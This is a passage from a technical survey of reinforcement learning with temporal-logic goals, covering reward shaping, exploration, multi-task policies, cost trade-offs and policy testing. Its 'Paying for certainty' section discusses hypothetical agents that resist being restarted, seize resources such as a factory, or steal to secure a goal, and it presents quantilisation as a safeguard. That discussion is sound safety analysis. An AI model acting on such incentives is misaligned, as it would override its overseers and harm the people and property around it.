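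With a discount factor below 1, the first term on the right vanishes as $T$ grows, and the second is the same for every policy. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, but the robot gets feedback as soon as it completes a subgoal.

The designer still has to choose the potentials. In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) calculate them by treating the automaton as a random process with assumed transition probabilities. They set each state's potential to the surrogate reward that the process would collect from that state. They start by assuming that all the moves the automaton allows are equally likely, and correct this assumption as data arrive. Estimating the probabilities from an untrained robot's runs alone would not help, because if the robot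 had never reached acceptance, every state would get a potential of 0.

In the five-subgoal task, suppose that the automaton can stay where it is, advance or fail, each with probability 1/3. A state's potential $V$ then depends on the next state's potential $V'$:

$$V = \tfrac13 V + \tfrac13 V' + \tfrac13 \cdot 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \tfrac12 V'.$$

If success is worth 1, the potential is 1/2 after four subgoals, 1/4 after three, and 1/32 at the start. The robot earns a larger bonus for each subgoal than for the one before, and if it fails, it loses whatever potential it had built up.

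The guarantee is narrower here than in the standard case. Bagatella and colleagues use eventual discounting, which discounts only at accepting states, so the leftover term does not vanish on a run that stops visiting them. Their proof covers only policies under which the discount shrinks to zero. Suppose the robot has completed four subgoals and can either wait forever or attempt the fifth with a 40% chance of success. Waiting keeps the potential of 1/2, while the attempt is worth 0.4 on the same scale. The shaped reward therefore favours waiting, which never satisfies the formula. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of each training episode would remove this error.

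Bagatella and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds and on three simulated robots: an arm, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker. In the grid worlds, its advantage grew with longer corridors and more zones. The robot results were noisier, but the method performed about as well as the better baselines on easy tasks and usually beat them on hard ones. The baselines were a bonus for rarely visited automaton states, a replay method described below, and the same learning algorithm without shaping. All of them used the automaton's reward, so the experiments do not show how well a good hand-written reward would have worked.

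### Directed exploration

Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes which actions the robot tries. A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, replace some of the random actions with informed guesses:

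1. Count how many transitions separate each automaton state from acceptance.
2. Pick a neighbouring automaton state that is one transition closer, and a place whose label triggers that transition.
3. Take the action that a neural network, trained in advance, predicts will bring the robot closer to that place while avoiding obstacles.

The share of exploratory actions falls to zero during training. The reward never changes, so the optimal policy stays the same and a misleading guess only slows learning. However, the reward that Wang and colleagues use in their experiments is rough. It gives 100 for the states that a Rabin automaton must visit infinitely often, but also 10 for those it may visit only finitely often. They point out that their exploration method works with any other reward.

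The experiments tested a simulated wheeled robot with noisy controls in building layouts it had not seen in training. A run counted as a success if the robot reached accepting states at least twice within 500 steps without violating the formula. The baselines were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) and a deep Q-network with random exploration. All had the same reward and total training time.

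On the easiest task, visiting three places among three to five obstacles, SAC did best. With 10 to 12 obstacles, the guided robot succeeded in 63% of runs after about 13 hours of training, while all the baselines were near 0%. With fewer obstacles but a fourth place and a rule about the order of visits, it succeeded in 62.5% of runs after about 42 hours, compared with 22.5% for the deep Q-network and 0% for the other two. On the last task, which combined two ordered visits with an endless patrol between two other places, the guided robot succeeded in 42.5% of runs and the baselines in none. It succeeded in 88.3% of runs on that task in the training layouts, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

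The automaton is only one source of these gains. To train the guiding network, Wang and colleagues divided each training layout into 144 cells and computed shortest paths around the obstacles. The baselines did not have this map. A designer with the same map could have written a reward for progress along the shortest path to the next place. That reward would have made a much stronger baseline, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

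### Replaying experience under other automaton states

A robot that has to go to the mailroom and then the desk may wander to the desk first. This earns no reward, but it shows how to get to the desk. The replay method of Voloshin and colleagues uses this experience. After each step from one position to another, the algorithm computes what the automaton would have done from each of its other states, and stores those versions of the step too. In one of them the robot has already been to the mailroom, so the step to the desk completes the task and earns a reward.

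Suppose a wandering robot in the five-subgoal example reaches the fifth place in a tenth of its runs, whatever it has done before. The stored data would then contain a rewarded step after about ten runs instead of 100,000. Q-learning could work backwards from that step, first to the paths that lead to the fifth place and then to the earlier subgoals.

Replay preserves the optimal policy because the environment moves the robot the same way whatever state the automaton is in, so the extra steps could have happened from those combined states. But replay doesn't take the robot anywhere new, so it is little help if the fifth place is at the end of a long corridor. It also requires an algorithm that can learn from steps its current policy did not take, so it can't simply be combined with PPO.

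In Bagatella and colleagues' grid-world tests, replay did not discourage the robot from entering forbidden areas. It was even less effective with neural networks. They suggest that some stored combinations of place and automaton state, such as the first place paired with a state the automaton could never be in there, can distort a network's estimates for nearby states.

### Graded truth and hand-written rewards

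Quantitative monitors replace true and false with degrees of truth. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) give every proposition a value between 0 and 1. The monitor combines these values with maxima and minima, as a robustness score does, and gives the robot the formula's current value as its reward on every step. Once the robot violates a pure safety formula, it receives a fixed penalty, or nothing, for the rest of the run.

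This does not preserve the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. For the formula F goal, suppose one route always brings the robot to a closeness of 0.9 but never to the goal, while another reaches the goal in half of the runs and stays at a closeness of 0 in the rest. In the long run, the monitor's expected reward per step is 0.9 for the first route and 0.5 for the second, although their satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 0.5.

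The designer also has to choose numbers again. Adalat and Belardinelli's specification for Cart-Pole is a hand-written dense reward in a more readable notation. It combines F G (at the goal position), with a weight of 2, and G balanced, with a weight of 4. The value of balanced falls steadily from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at 12 degrees.

Unusually for this literature, their experiments include the environments' own hand-written rewards. They trained agents in 12 small environments, including the standard control problems, and measured how much of the task an agent had completed at the end of each episode, averaged over training. The agents never saw this measure. The table gives half of the results.

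| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| Pendulum | 74% | 45% | 72% |
| Mountain-Car | 40% | 37% | 42% |
| Taxi | 71% | 47% | 53% |
| Frozen Lake (crossing ice with holes) | 59% | 62% | 59% |
| Island Navigation (avoiding water) | 97% | 76% | 77% |

The hand-written reward had the highest completion in nine of the 12 environments, the quantitative monitor in two and the true-or-false monitor in one. The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one everywhere except Frozen Lake, sometimes by very little. On Acrobot, using the quantitative monitor instead of the true-or-false one raised completion from very low to very high.

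Adalat and Belardinelli note that some hand-written rewards use information that the agent cannot observe, whereas their monitors do not. But they also defined the completion measure themselves. For Cart-Pole, it averages the two quantities in their formula, one of which is a goal position that the standard reward ignores. The standard reward still scored 45%, compared with 33% for the monitor. The hand-written rewards are also the defaults that come with the environments, so carefully tuned ones might have done better. Because the scores are averaged over training, they also reflect learning speed, as Booth and colleagues' rankings did.

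### Gradients through a simulator

All the methods so far learn by trying actions and observing the results. A differentiable simulator can also calculate how a small change in each action would change the rest of the run. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses this information to learn from temporal-logic formulas.

In the parking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at a constant rate $a$ and stops after $50/a$ metres. It has to stop between 10 and 20 metres away, before a strip of grass, so any rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s² works. At 2 m/s² it ends up on the grass. A true-or-false label changes only at 2.5 and 5 m/s², so its slope at 2 m/s² is zero and the car can't use it to learn to brake harder.

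Bozkurt, Belta and Lin therefore use soft labels. If a proposition is true when a margin $g(s)$ is positive, its soft label is the probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(s)}},$$

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The automaton is then in several states at once, each with a probability, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. The reward and discounting otherwise follow the earlier scheme with two discount factors. Every step of the calculation now has a slope, so the algorithm can adjust the policy directly.

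Soft labels reportedly keep the objective correct as long as they become exactly 0 or 1 beyond some threshold, but they change it close to a boundary. Suppose a robot parks just outside its goal, where the soft label for "goal" is 0.1. For the formula F goal, the automaton's probability of having reached the goal after $n$ steps is $1 - 0.9^n$, which exceeds 0.99 after 50 steps, although the robot never arrives. A steeper label curve narrows this zone but also flattens the slope further away, where the robot needs it, so the designer has to tune the curve.

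The experiments simulated a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker. The legged robots had to stay above a critical height, keep returning to a safer height, speed up and then stop. On the cart and the hopper, the algorithms that used gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. PPO needed the full 100 million steps on the hopper, and SAC never learned the cart task in any of five training runs. On the two-legged runner, the algorithms that used gradients reached returns above 0.9, while PPO's return was still lower after 100 million steps.

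When Bozkurt and colleagues shortened each formula to a single "eventually", all the algorithms scored above 0.9. This suggests that the longer formulas were the obstacle, not the bodies. But the scores are returns under the soft reward, not the share of runs that satisfied the formula. PPO and SAC also learned from that reward, and the study includes no hand-written reward for comparison. Moving to a real robot would require a simulator with accurate gradients, which are difficult to compute when feet hit the ground.

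### One policy for many formulas

A policy trained on one automaton doesn't work for another, so even a small change to the task requires training a new one. Multi-task methods train a single policy on many formulas, then apply it to new ones without further training. This also helps when success is rare, because training can begin with formulas that an untrained policy will sometimes satisfy by chance. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) starts with tasks of the form F a and moves on to longer ones once the agent does well.

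The policy needs two inputs: the state of the environment and a description of what remains to be done. LTL2Action (2021), an early system, uses the formula itself as the description. After each step, it rewrites the formula to leave only the unfinished part, so F (mailroom and F desk) becomes F desk once the robot has been to the mailroom. A neural network takes this remaining formula as input. The agent receives a reward when nothing remains. That never happens for an endless patrol, so the system handles only guarantee formulas.

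DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate introduced in 2025, covers all of LTL. Its policy receives a sequence of subgoals, each with labels to reach and labels to avoid. For an unseen formula, DeepLTL builds the automaton, lists the paths that lead to repeated acceptance, and turns each path into a sequence. A second network estimates which sequence the agent is most likely to complete from its current position. The policy sees the whole sequence, so it can prepare for later subgoals. However, the number of paths grows very quickly with the size of the automaton.

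*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy only the current subgoal. Its system, GenZ-LTL, also builds the automaton and extracts subgoals from its paths, but trains the policy on single subgoals only. In the opening example, the robot would therefore practise tasks with a success rate of one in ten rather than one in 100,000. A sequence of 12 subgoals is no further from the policy's training than a sequence of two.

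GenZ-LTL also merges the robot's sensor readings into one set for "reach" and one for "avoid", since a zone's colour doesn't matter once the subgoal determines whether to reach or avoid it. Merging works if the robot has a similar sensor for each label. The policy treats the labels to avoid as a hard constraint, using a reachability value that records the worst violation on a run. If the robot takes much longer over a subgoal than it ever did in training, the system treats the subgoal as impossible and tries another.

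Working on one subgoal at a time can make a robot miss solutions, as Abate and colleagues show with an example of two rooms that each contain a parcel. One room also has a hammer and the other a wrench, and one-way conveyor belts lead into the rooms. The task is to fetch a parcel and then a specified tool. A robot given only the subgoal "fetch a parcel" has to guess which room to enter, so it succeeds at most half the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss solutions in this way.

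SemLTL, a system by Abate and colleagues, is designed to look ahead without listing every path. It uses a newer translation in which each automaton state carries a formula for what remains to be done. For patrols, where the remaining task never changes, the state also carries a second formula that tracks the current round. The policy receives a list of numbers computed from these formulas.

Some of the numbers measure progress. For the formula F mailroom and F G dock, the method treats the two parts as independent yes-or-no variables. One of their four combinations makes the formula true, so the score is 0.25. After a visit to the mailroom, only F G dock remains, with a score of 0.5, so the label "mailroom" gets a value of +0.25 and "dock" gets 0. These scores are rough, since F stairs and G (not stairs) also gets 0.25 although it is impossible. Other numbers record which labels will matter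 after the next one, such as "dock" after "mailroom". In the conveyor example, SemLTL learned to choose the right room, but it succeeded only half the time without this second group of numbers.

For an unseen formula, SemLTL builds only the automaton states that the robot reaches. On one group of tasks, the full automaton had 1,072 states on average, and SemLTL built about seven.

Both papers used the same two environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters, and in ZoneEnv a simulated robot drives among coloured zones. The table shows success rates on tasks that a finite run can complete.

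| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: four harder tasks, LetterWorld | 24% | 76% | 95% | not tested |
| Guo and colleagues: four harder tasks, ZoneEnv | 12% | 87% | 98% | not tested |
| Abate and colleagues: small tasks, LetterWorld | 67% | 98% | not tested | 98% |
| Abate and colleagues: small tasks, ZoneEnv | 52% | 93% | not tested | 92% |
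| Abate and colleagues: large safety tasks, LetterWorld | 12% | no action within 10 minutes | not tested | 91% |
| Abate and colleagues: large safety tasks, ZoneEnv | 39% | no action within 10 minutes | not tested | 79% |

DeepLTL remains competitive when the automaton is small enough to search. On Guo and colleagues' four easier ZoneEnv tasks, its successful runs took 220 steps on average, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL, which is consistent with the idea that taking later subgoals into account allows more efficient routes. GenZ-LTL was much safer on two long patrols in ZoneEnv, entering a forbidden zone in 7% and 3% of runs, compared with 39% and 38% for DeepLTL.

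None of these systems is guaranteed to find the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. SemLTL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and uses ordinary discounting. Abate and colleagues mention that correcting the resulting bias requires a more carefully designed reward.

The baselines in both papers are strong, but they are all multi-task methods for logical tasks. Neither paper includes a comparison with a specialist trained on one of the test formulas with a well-tuned hand-written reward, which would show how much performance a general policy loses. The settings are also very unlike an office or a warehouse. The labels are always correct, and an "unseen" formula rearranges letters or colours that the agent knows from training. Abate and colleagues leave real robots with unknown labelling functions to future work.

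## Costs, partial success and extreme caution

Even if the robot learns the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, the designer may dislike the result. The formula doesn't account for the energy the robot used or the furniture it hit, and an almost finished job scores the same as one the robot never started.

### Ties at 1 and at 0

If the docking robot's building had a third route, a tour of 2,000 moves that always ends at the dock, its satisfaction probability would be 1, the same as for the 20-move corridor. A policy that takes the corridor and knocks over a vase at every corner would also score 1, because no proposition mentions vases. Which of these policies the robot learns depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the initial estimates and how the algorithm breaks ties.

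When no policy can succeed, all policies tie at 0. Suppose the parcel robot has the formula F desk and G (not stairs), and building work leaves the stairwell as the only way to the desk. The robot scores 0 whether it crosses the stairwell in four steps and delivers the parcel, waits in the mailroom, or drives up and down the stairs all day. Checking the formula in advance would not reveal the problem, since the robot could satisfy it in another building.

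Some sensible formulas also give every policy a score of 0, as with the patrolling robot that was almost certain to hit an obstacle eventually. A robot with a 1 in 10 chance of falling over each day and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance both score 0 on G (not fallen), although the first lasts ten days on average and the second 27 years.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, including Markov rewards, reward machines, long-run average rewards and LTL. For each ordered pair, they proved whether the first formalism can reproduce every ranking of policies that the second can produce, in every finite environment, considering only policies that depend on the current state. Reproducing a whole ranking is a stricter test than making the right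 policy optimal, which matters for their main example of something LTL can express and a Markov reward cannot.

In that example, an agent can stay where it is or move to a state that it can never leave. For instance, a robot on a ledge might step off with probability $\alpha$ at each time step. The formula "never leave the ledge" is satisfied with probability 1 if $\alpha = 0$ and probability 0 for any positive $\alpha$. A discounted return cannot jump like this because a tiny risk at each step barely changes it. A discounted reward machine has the same limitation.

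The reverse example has one state and three actions that all lead back to it. Suppose the actions are a robot's low, medium and high power modes, and the designer prefers low to medium and medium to high. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 express this preference. An LTL formula cannot, because nothing here is random. Each policy of always taking the same action produces a single trajectory, which either satisfies the formula or violates it, so a formula can sort the three policies into at most two groups.

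These two gaps are not equally important in practice. A Markov reward that penalises stepping off the ledge already makes staying on it the best policy. It cannot express complete indifference between a robot that steps off immediately and one that steps off once in a billion steps, but few designers are indifferent between those. A designer who cares about energy, however, soon needs to rank more than two outcomes.

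A designer may want at least a 50% chance of success and not care how far the chance exceeds that. Subramani and colleagues show that no objective that gives each trajectory a number and averages the numbers can express this preference. If certain success is better than certain failure, the successful trajectory must have the higher number, so a greater chance of success always raises the average. Satisfaction probability is an average of this kind, so the designer has to apply the threshold to the probability itself.

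The other result is about lexicographic rankings, which compare policies on one quantity and use a second only to break exact ties. Subramani and colleagues give an example in which no assignment of real numbers to policies reproduces such a ranking. For each value of the first quantity, the policies with that value would need an interval of scores within which the second quantity could rank them, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, but the first quantity can take any value between 0 and 1, and there are more such values than rational numbers.

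The threshold violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and the lexicographic ranking violates the continuity axiom. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such preferences are reasonable and do not study how hard each formalism is to optimise.

### Two policies, three rules

Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.999 at a cost of 1, and policy B succeeds with probability 0.9991 at a cost of 1,000. Three common rules for combining success and cost do not all give the same ranking of these policies.

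If the designer ranks by probability and uses cost only to break ties, B wins. The cost plays no part, because the probabilities differ slightly. If the designer requires a probability of at least 0.99 and then minimises cost, A wins. The remaining rule is a weighted sum. If success is worth $w$, B wins only when

$$0.9991w - 1000 > 0.999w - 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w > 9{,}990{,}000.$$

So the weighted sum chooses B only if success is worth about 10 million times as much as policy A costs.

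The threshold looks like the sensible rule until another policy appears. Let policy C succeed with probability 0.9901 at a cost of 0.9.

| Rule | A or B | A, B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, then lowest cost | B | B |
| Probability of at least 0.99, then lowest cost | A | C |
| Weighted sum, success worth 1,000 | A | A |
| Weighted sum, success worth 20 million | B | B |

C has a cost 0.1 units lower than A but fails almost ten times as often. The threshold rule still ranks C above A because it does not count any increase in the probability of success above 0.99. The weighted sum is highest for A at any $w$ between about 11.2 and 9.99 million, so a very rough estimate of the value of success is enough in this example.

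That is an argument for ordinary rewards, provided the designer can say what success is worth. A threshold makes more sense when the minimum is set externally, for example by a legal safety standard or a contract. Ranking by probability alone suits a designer who would accept any cost for any improvement. Maximising satisfaction probability and using cost only to break ties implies this preference, though hardly any designer would choose it knowingly.

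### The cheapest policy that always succeeds

If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, the designer can make the formula a requirement and choose the policy with the lowest cost among those that meet it. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) recommends this as an alternative to adjusting a cost function until it produces the right behaviour. Under some assumptions about the environment, the paper reduces the problem to reaching certain states and bounds the number of samples that learning requires.

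When the designer knows the transition probabilities, software can compute the policy directly. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with occupancy measures. An occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$y_{sa} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

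The expected return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,y_{sa}$ over all states and actions, which is linear in $y$. The numbers $y_{sa}$ must also satisfy balance conditions, since a policy can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives. These conditions are linear too, so standard linear-programming software can find the highest expected return.

This measure is not enough to check the formula, because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight. Kalagarla and colleagues add a second measure for satisfaction, and use variables that can only be 0 or 1 to make both measures describe the same policy. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is generally harder to solve than a linear one. Solving it gives the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy the formula with probability 1, which excludes both A and B.

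Some researchers prefer discounted rewards to long-run averages because an average can neglect the early part of a mission. Kazemi and colleagues object that discounting neglects the long run in tasks that never end. They study goals that no early behaviour can ruin, such as GF a and GF b. If the robot can get from any state to any other, the highest probability of satisfying such a goal is either 0 or 1. When the goal is possible, many policies may tie at 1, so a second objective is needed to choose between them. Their algorithm learns the policy with the highest average reward among those most likely to satisfy the goal, without resetting the robot.

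Combining a goal without a deadline and a running reward can leave the designer with no best policy at all. Suppose a robot must eventually dock and earns 1 for every step it spends dusting shelves. If it leaves the shelves with probability $\varepsilon$ on each step, it docks with probability 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, and its expected return is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 50 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 99 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The robot can always earn more by leaving less often, but only a robot that never docks reaches the limit of 100. A deadline for docking removes the problem. Restricting the robot to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state also removes it, but then the robot has to leave the shelves after one step, because otherwise it would stay forever.

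Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, note that deep reinforcement learning often produces policies that ignore the formula, because signs of satisfying it are rare while other rewards are plentiful. Their method gives extra reward for behaviour that partly complies with the formula. They prove that optimising this shaped reward yields a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. In their experiments, it outperformed earlier shaping methods when combined with the ordinary reward.

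### Meeting a threshold

Often no policy succeeds with certainty, so the designer has to choose a minimum probability of success. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) describes an algorithm intended to meet this minimum while the agent is still learning. The agent switches between a policy that prioritises satisfying the formula and one that only learns to maximise reward. The algorithm estimates how often the first policy succeeds and adjusts the switching probability accordingly.

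Suppose the agent picks one of the two policies at the start of each run. The formula policy succeeds in 99.9% of its runs, and the reward policy never succeeds. To succeed in 99% of all runs, the agent has to pick the formula policy with probability 0.99/0.999, or about 99.1%.

This is a reasonable way to explore, but it also reveals an odd effect of thresholds. If doing nothing costs 0, a robot that follows policy A in 99.1% of runs and does nothing in the rest meets the 0.99 requirement at a cost of 0.991, slightly less than A alone. The lowest-cost way to meet a threshold can therefore be to choose at random whether to attempt each delivery, which leaves some customers with no chance of getting their parcel. A designer who objects to this can require a deterministic policy.

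*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers reach-avoid tasks, such as a warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock without hitting a worker, with probability at least $p$, while using as little battery as possible. In states where some policy can achieve $p$, the agent minimises cost subject to that requirement. In other states, it tries to raise the probability of reaching the goal safely.

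To apply this rule, the agent has to estimate its own probability of success. It can use a value $v$ that is 1 at the target, 0 in forbidden states, and elsewhere $\gamma$ times its expected value at the next state. A run that reaches the target after $T$ moves contributes $\gamma^T$ instead of 1. As a result, $v$ is never higher than the true probability, but it can be far too low on long routes. For the docking robot with a discount factor of 0.99, $v$ is 0.891 on the short route and 0.818 on the safe corridor. With $p = 0.9$, neither route would appear good enough, although the corridor always succeeds.

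Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing each estimate by the average discount on successful runs. That average is 0.99 on the short route and 0.818 on the corridor, so the estimates become 0.9 and 1, the correct values.

The plain value gives an untrained agent no signal until it reaches the target, so Pan and colleagues replace it with a max-min value that uses graded information about the target. On a simulated one-legged hopper with noisy controls, this raised the success rate from 32% to 94%. However, the corrected estimate is approximate and no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, so in practice $p$ is closer to a tuning setting than a guarantee.

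They also varied $p$ on the hopper. At $p = 0$, the robot barely moved, which kept the cost low, but it rarely succeeded. Between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the target at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate hardly improved. This is a mild version of the choice between A and B in a trained robot, and it suggests a designer should plot cost against several thresholds before choosing one.

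Pan and colleagues argue that weighted sums are poorly suited to such problems and need careful tuning. Their method achieved lower costs than a fixed weighted sum in most of their tests, but the two approaches also used different learning algorithms, so the results don't rule out that another weight would have worked.

### When no policy can succeed

The parcel robot that can reach the desk only through the stairwell needs another kind of rule. Minimal-violation methods search for the policy that breaks the formula least, so the designer must first decide how to measure violations.

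One option is to let the automaton ignore a label for a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step for ignoring "stairs" and 50 for failing to deliver the parcel. Crossing the stairwell takes four steps and incurs a penalty of 4, so the robot crosses. If the designer raises the stairwell penalty above 12.5 per step, the robot stays in the mailroom. The penalties determine which clause the robot violates, and the original formula doesn't specify them. If the stairwell ban protects people and the delivery is routine, the designer can instead rank the ban above the delivery, so that the robot never enters the stairwell to deliver a parcel.

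Another option is to measure progress. In 2015, Bruno Lacerda, David Parker and Nick Hawes proposed a method that first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises progress towards completing it, and finally minimises cost. If the robot can reach the mailroom but not the desk, it still goes to the mailroom. Whether this helps depends on the task. Half a patrol is probably better than none, but picking up a parcel and abandoning it in a corridor may be worse than leaving it in the mailroom.

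When every policy eventually violates a safety formula, a natural measure is the expected time before the first violation. This ranks the robot that lasts 27 years above the one that lasts ten days. The standard Cart-Pole reward also measures this time, so the expected sum of rewards can distinguish between policies that all have zero probability of satisfying G up. A robustness score is another measure of degree, based on margins instead of time.

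### Paying for certainty

An agent that cares only about the probability of satisfying its goal will use almost any amount of resources to raise that probability slightly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that this can make even a limited goal dangerous. A very capable agent with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is dangerous because it can always use more resources. Giving it a fixed target, such as one million paperclips, doesn't solve this if it maximises the probability of reaching the target, because it can never be completely sure that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or its sensors may be faulty. It therefore has a reason to count again, make spares and build better instruments, and nothing in its goal weighs against the resources this takes.

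Suppose that each inspection finds and repairs nine out of ten remaining faults, so that the probability of failure after $n$ inspections is $10^{-n}$. The tenth inspection then raises the probability of success by

$$10^{-9} - 10^{-10} = 9 \times 10^{-10}.$$

An agent that maximises this probability carries out the tenth inspection whatever it costs, and then the eleventh.

The docking robot has no such incentive once it has docked. Its automaton is in the accepting state, so its satisfaction probability is exactly 1 and no action can increase it. Bostrom's argument applies only if there is doubt about whether a proposition is true or if the task's success still depends on the future. Real detectors always leave some doubt. If the designer scores the agent on the detector's output instead of the facts, the agent has a reason to secure that output, which may be worse. Any clause of the form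 G (not stolen) depends on the future as long as the agent runs, so additional guarding might always help.

One reply is that learning agents are not perfect maximisers. An agent would need about 760,000 runs of each policy to tell A and B apart by trial and error, with a difference of two standard errors. An ordinary learning algorithm would usually miss such a small advantage. But this protection comes from the agent's limitations, and it weakens as agents improve. An agent with an accurate model of its environment could calculate the difference without any trials.

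Another reply is to include costs in the objective. If success is worth a million and each inspection costs 1, the sixth inspection adds 9 to the expected value before its cost and the seventh adds only 0.9, so the agent stops after six. This works for every cost the designer includes, but harm the designer forgot, such as damage to the vases in the corridor, still carries no penalty.

An agent with a threshold of 0.99 reaches it after two inspections and neither gains nor loses from a third. Every policy above the threshold counts as equally good, including one that takes over a factory to push the probability as high as possible. Bostrom points out that an agent looking for any good-enough plan might choose this one, since a plan to maximise the probability is sure to meet the threshold. Minimising cost above the threshold makes the choice less arbitrary, but the lowest-cost plan may be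 to steal the paperclips if the designer has not counted theft as a cost.

A time limit removes a different part of the incentive, the reason to gather resources indefinitely. If the task is to have a million paperclips by Friday, nothing the agent does after Friday can change whether it succeeded. Before Friday, it has just as much reason to make sure it succeeds, and perhaps more reason to hurry. It can also ignore any damage that appears after the deadline. Once Friday has passed, all actions give the same probability of success, so the formula gives the agent no reason to stop. The designer could add a clause requiring the agent to stay idle from then on, but an agent maximising the probability of satisfying that clause has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it.

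Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard the agent optimises. The designer supplies a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that human operators would make. The agent ranks them by expected success and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$ of the distribution. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

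$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If one in a million of the operator's plans would wreck the warehouse and $q = 0.01$, the agent wrecks it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The designer does not have to list the possible harms in advance. A maximiser has no such limit and always chooses the plan that wrecks the warehouse if that plan has the highest probability of delivering the parcel.

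The bound limits harm only relative to the base distribution, so if operators' plans often cause harm, the agent's may too. If only one plan in a thousand would deliver the parcel, a random choice from the best 1% succeeds one time in ten, and the designer must either accept this or weaken the bound with a smaller $q$. The bound also weakens if the agent quantilises each decision separately. Over ten decisions with $q = 0.01$, a harmful sequence can become up to $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so the bound no longer rules anything out. To avoid this, the agent has to choose a policy for the whole task at once, which requires the designer to supply a base distribution over complete policies.

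## Checking and explaining a trained policy

Researchers often call temporal-logic methods "interpretable". That can mean any of four things:

- People can read the goal. Anyone who knows the notation can see from (not pit) U dock what the robot is supposed to do.
- The value has a meaning. A value of 0.93 is a prediction that the robot will succeed in 93% of runs. A return of 412 usually has no such meaning, because many combinations of bonuses and penalties add up to 412.
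- People can see which stage the robot has reached. The automaton's state shows whether the parcel robot has already been to the mailroom.
- People can understand the robot's choices, for example why it turned left at a particular corner.

Temporal logic supports the claim about stages as long as the labels are correct. It also lets the value be read as the probability of satisfying the goal, though the trained estimate can be wrong. Experiments have to test whether people can understand the goal as written, and the results so far are poor.

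Temporal logic helps least with explaining the robot's choices. If the policy is a neural network, each action depends on thousands or millions of weights, and neither the formula nor the automaton refers to them. Estimates of 0.93 for turning left and 0.88 for turning right show which action is more likely to work, according to the network, but not what in the camera image led to those estimates. The designer can still test how well the policy works without understanding the network.

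### Testing on fresh runs

The most direct test is to run the policy many times and count the successes. The designer turns off learning and exploration, decides in advance how many runs to make, and starts them under the conditions the robot will face in use. Someone should also watch some of the runs, because a test that uses the same detectors as training will contain the same detection errors.

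Suppose the robot succeeds in all 3,000 runs. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of this would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

If the policy completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. In general, $n$ runs without a failure give a bound of about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs. That may be feasible in a fast simulator but not with a real robot.

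In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) conclude that an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. That is a little generous, since a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the result applies only to similar conditions, and might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous vehicles.

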